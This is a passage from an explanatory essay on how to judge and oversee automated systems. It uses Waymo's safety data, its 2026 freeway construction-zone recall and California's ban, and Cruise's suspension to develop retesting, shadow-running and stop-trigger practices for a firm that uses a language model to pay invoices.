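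Koopman objected to comparing new robotaxis with a human-driven fleet that includes 20-year-old cars, and CleanTechnica's writer also raised vehicle age. Waymo's answer is a study with the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021 and 92% fewer than cars of all ages. Vehicle age therefore seems to explain little of the difference, although Waymo took part in the study.

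The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that nobody has good local figures for how far sober drivers travel, so it cannot calculate their crash rate. A rough limit comes from the extreme assumption that impaired drivers account for half of the expected injury crashes but almost none of the miles. Waymo would then still have about 64% fewer injury crashes than everyone else.

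Robotaxis drive some miles with nobody inside, so injury crashes could fall partly because there are fewer people to injure. Waymo answers this objection well by pointing out that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.

Waymo is less convincing on whether robotaxis could cause more crashes by adding traffic. It argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel the benefit. If robotaxi trips replaced human driving, the increase would have to be far larger. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 18% of the human rate, so about 5.6 robotaxi miles would have to replace each human mile. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a safer bus ride can add risk from the first mile.

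Waymo's own staff do most of this analysis. They published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, in papers including Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, and the company releases the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Anyone who does so needs to account for changes in the reporting rules. According to Waymo's release notes (2025), federal rules stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes in June 2025, but not others. The number of reported crashes could therefore fall after that date even if the cars drove no better, so Waymo dropped its comparison of minor crashes.

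The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, even if its behaviour contributed, because police data also leave out vehicles that had no contact. Illegal passes of school buses do not appear unless they end in a crash.

Pooling the software releases is a bigger problem for anyone deciding whether to renew permission. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent and, correctly, that smaller groups would give less certain results. By the rule of three, a single release would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it is no worse than human drivers. That would take seven weeks at the two million miles a week that Waymo covered in late 2025, and the company may replace the release before then.

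The benchmark covers no freeways. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison and does not make clear whether the 271.3 million miles include any of them. If they do, the overall figures may look slightly too good, since freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Either way, the 95% and 82% reductions are evidence about surface streets, and a regulator should not use them to judge freeway driving.

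### The freeway suspension

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. According to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, the company had tested the cars over millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads.

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a planned construction zone, and five more such events followed on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

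On 8 June Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 of its vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. The recall updated their software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote staff could help more if a car entered a zone. Every affected car had the new software by 29 June.

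Public freeway rides resumed on 29 July, starting in Phoenix with customers from an interest list, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Gizmodo quotes Waymo as saying the service would include "areas with construction". The company was therefore relying on the repair to work, though it could still route cars around closures it knew about.

On 5 November three Waymos drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. On 11 November California's DMV called Waymo's driverless operation on the state's freeways "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. It had offered them in five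 of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, CNN).

The order changed Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo could still test on freeways with a trained specialist at the wheel, and kept carrying passengers on surface streets, with more than half a million trips a week. The restriction has no fixed end date. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it will stay until Waymo demonstrates effective corrections. It was still in force when Popa wrote on 19 November.

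### Why the fix was hard to judge

A good crash record did not reveal this fault. The incidents on US 101 caused no collisions or injuries, but that is weak reassurance because three entries without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision risk of up to 63% per entry.

The repair should also be judged by closures encountered rather than miles driven, because most freeway miles contain no closed lanes. Suppose the old software drove into one in every 500 closures it encountered. To show that the new software does better, Waymo would need about 1,500 closures without a mistake. The closures would also have to vary, since a car that handles a planned closure in Phoenix may still misread a line of cones in California.

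The drawback of the DMV's order is that some people who cannot take a Waymo on the freeway will go with a human driver instead, and may be no safer, judging by Waymo's record on city streets. But the people most at risk are road workers on foot, who get little benefit from the service and cannot easily move out of the way of a fast car. Waymo had also already been given a chance to repair the fault. A limited suspension was reasonable on that evidence.

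Waymo could have acted sooner in November. In May it restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered a construction zone. In November at least one of its cars was still driving on Interstate 280 in the Bay Area the day after three cars had entered a construction zone. That car would not have been there if the company had set a rule in July to stop freeway service after any repeat of the recalled fault.

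California has begun to collect more evidence of this kind. Its 2026 rules require companies to report system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck, as well as the distance driven. They also let the DMV limit the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles can drive, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Since July, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, as Inside Global Tech explains.

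California dropped its count of "disengagements", times when a test driver or the system switched off automated driving. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that many of these were routine or precautionary and revealed little about safety. The count could also have discouraged caution, because a company could improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over.

### What recalls can and cannot establish

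In the United States, a recall is a formal process for correcting a safety defect, and the remedy may be a software update. Waymo owns its cars and can update the whole fleet in days, so a faulty release need not stay on the road for long. But the speed of a repair is no evidence that it works. Waymo's three recalls between December 2025 and June 2026 had mixed results:

| Fault | Vehicles | What happened after the first remedy |
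|---|---|---|
| Driving on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | NHTSA later asked whether the fix had worked, since most of the incidents it counted came afterwards |
| Driving into standing water | 3,791 | Tighter weather limits applied while engineers worked on a permanent repair |
| Driving into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Three more cars entered a closure in November |

The flooded-road recall followed the safer order, with tighter limits first and the repair later. Waymo could have done something similar in July by reopening freeways to its cars only at times and places without planned roadworks, though the cars could still have encountered closures that appeared without warning.

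### Why Cruise lost more

California was stricter with Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in 2023. On 2 October, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian after another vehicle had thrown her into its path. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, though the company could still test with a driver. The California State Assembly lists both suspended permits as lost, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

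The injury was much worse than any known from Waymo's freeway incidents. The fault was also harder to contain. Keeping Cruise off freeways or out of one district would not have been enough, because a car can hit a pedestrian on almost any city street.

The DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting the crash by first showing officials a video that stopped before the dragging. Cruise disputed this at the time, but in 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. Cruise's unreliable reporting is probably the best reason for the difference in treatment. When a company reports a fault honestly, a regulator can withdraw permission for the places where the fault matters and keep relying on the rest of the record. If the company's reports are unreliable, the regulator has much less evidence to support any of the company's permissions.

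### When the system changes

UN Regulation 156, which applies in Europe and Japan among other places, requires carmakers to have an audited process for managing software updates. Before sending out an update, the carmaker must work out whether it affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the carmaker may need a new or extended approval. Each car carries identification numbers for the relevant software, so an inspector can check which version it has.

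American carmakers generally do not need NHTSA's approval before an update. California reviews some larger changes. The DMV has a separate application for changing a permit's operating limits, and the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved a revised passenger safety plan for a wider territory and a new vehicle, the Ojai. These reviews cover a new city or vehicle more reliably than a small software change, but a small change caused the school-bus fault.

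The FDA can approve future changes to medical software in advance, which suits systems that change often. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it intends, how it will develop and test them, and its assessment of their benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for broken bones in X-rays from two types of scanner. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software for a third type and release the new version only if that version finds at least 95% of fractures on a fixed set of images and does no worse on the original scanners. Using the software to look for tumours would need a new review because it would be a different medical use.

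Such a plan would have helped in Utah, where Doctronic could make its prescription software less cautious without restarting the count of reviewed cases. But a plan works best when the company that writes it also controls the changes. A firm that rents a language model usually learns of a new version when the developer announces it, and may learn little about what has changed. Epoch AI tested the successors to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra only about a month after testing those models.

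The invoice firm should therefore plan its tests instead of trying to predict the changes. It should use a fixed version of the model where the developer offers one, so that the model does not change in the middle of a batch. Developers eventually retire old versions, so the firm will still need to test the next one, but it will have more time to do so.

### Which evidence carries over

The firm does not have to start again with each release. Some of its evidence concerns the model, and some concerns the invoices, the clerks or the payment system, which a new model leaves unchanged. Moving the same model to a new kind of invoice has almost the opposite effect:

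| Evidence | New version, same invoices | Same version, new kind of invoice |
|---|---|---|
| The model's error rate | Test again | Test again on the new kind |
| How often each kind of invoice arrives | Still valid | Collect new figures |
| What an uncaught error costs | Mostly still valid | Estimate again |
| Payment limits and account checks | Still valid if nobody changed them, but try to get past them | Check that they cover the new kind |
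| The share of errors that clerks catch | Measure again, because the errors may look different | Measure again |
| Past incidents | Use every one as a test | Use those that could happen again |

California applies the same idea to test miles. According to *California sets rules for driverless trucking* (Cannon, 2026), the state counts some miles driven elsewhere only if the operating domain is comparable.

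Much of the retesting costs almost nothing, because the firm already has 1,700 invoices with verified answers and ordinary software can compare a new version's entries with them. The firm should count the errors and also check which invoices changed. Suppose the March release got 17 wrong and its successor gets 15 wrong, having corrected 11 of the old errors and made nine new ones. The total falls by only two, although 20 invoices changed between right and wrong. If seven of the nine new errors are on credit notes, the firm has found a fault that it should deal with before it lets the release pay anything.

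Testing on old invoices cannot reveal problems with new layouts, so the firm should also run the new version in shadow for a week while the old one stays in use. That would cover about 2,100 routine invoices. If each version gets 1% wrong and their errors rarely overlap, they will disagree on about 42, which a senior clerk can settle in roughly four hours. The clerk should also check a small sample of the invoices where the versions agree.

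However small the developer says the update is, the firm should always rerun the tests for rare but expensive errors, including the test on the 300 invoices with changed bank details. It should also submit a payment of $5,001 to check that the bank still refuses it, since an employee may have changed the payment limit months ago.

### Triggers for stepping back

A manager who decides what counts as a serious problem only after it occurs will be under pressure to keep the system running. Customers are waiting, the staff who used to do the work may have other duties, and each incident can look like an exception. The firm should therefore fix its triggers before it grants permission, and let the payment system carry out as many of them as possible:

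| Trigger | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| Any payment to an account outside the supplier file | All automatic payments stop |
| Two or more errors found in a batch's 20 checks | The batch waits while a clerk checks 100 more invoices from it |
| Eight or more errors found in a month's 400 checks | The limit returns to $1,000, and clerks check every payment the next day |
| The same new fault on two invoices | That kind of invoice goes back to the clerks |
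| Clerks catch fewer than 30 of 50 planted errors | The limit returns to $1,000 until the firm has a better check |
| A new version of the model | The new version starts in shadow running |

The numbers come from a trade-off between false alarms and missed problems. If the model gets 1% of invoices wrong and clerks catch 80% of errors, the batch trigger goes off needlessly in about one month in five. Each false alarm costs around $400 in extra checks. If a fault raises the error rate to 10%, the trigger has about an 86% chance of going off within three batches.

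The monthly trigger is meant to catch slower decline. At a 1% error rate, clerks would find eight or more errors in only about 2% of months. At 3%, they would find that many in about 74% of months. A lower trigger would catch the decline sooner but would also send the firm back to daily checks more often when accuracy had not declined.

Some events should prompt action the first time they happen. For example, a single payment to an unknown account means that a control has failed. After the recall, Waymo's freeway fault was also such an event, because the company had told regulators that it had a remedy.

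Anyone who works with the system should be able to stop it, but only the finance manager should be able to restart it, because a needless stop usually takes up a few hours of clerks' time, while a premature restart can send out hundreds of wrong payments. The conditions for restarting should be in writing. After a fault with credit notes, for example, the repaired system might have to handle every credit note that caused trouble and then 300 new ones without an error, which would put its error rate on them below about 1%. It should then restart at the $1,000 limit, even if its limit had reached $5,000 before the fault.

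Finally, permission should expire on a set date, so that someone has to show why the system should continue. Every six months, the finance manager could review the errors, the current mix of invoices, the clerks' catch rate and any changes to the software. If nobody renews the permission by the deadline, the model can still prepare payments, but the bank will not release them without a clerk's code.
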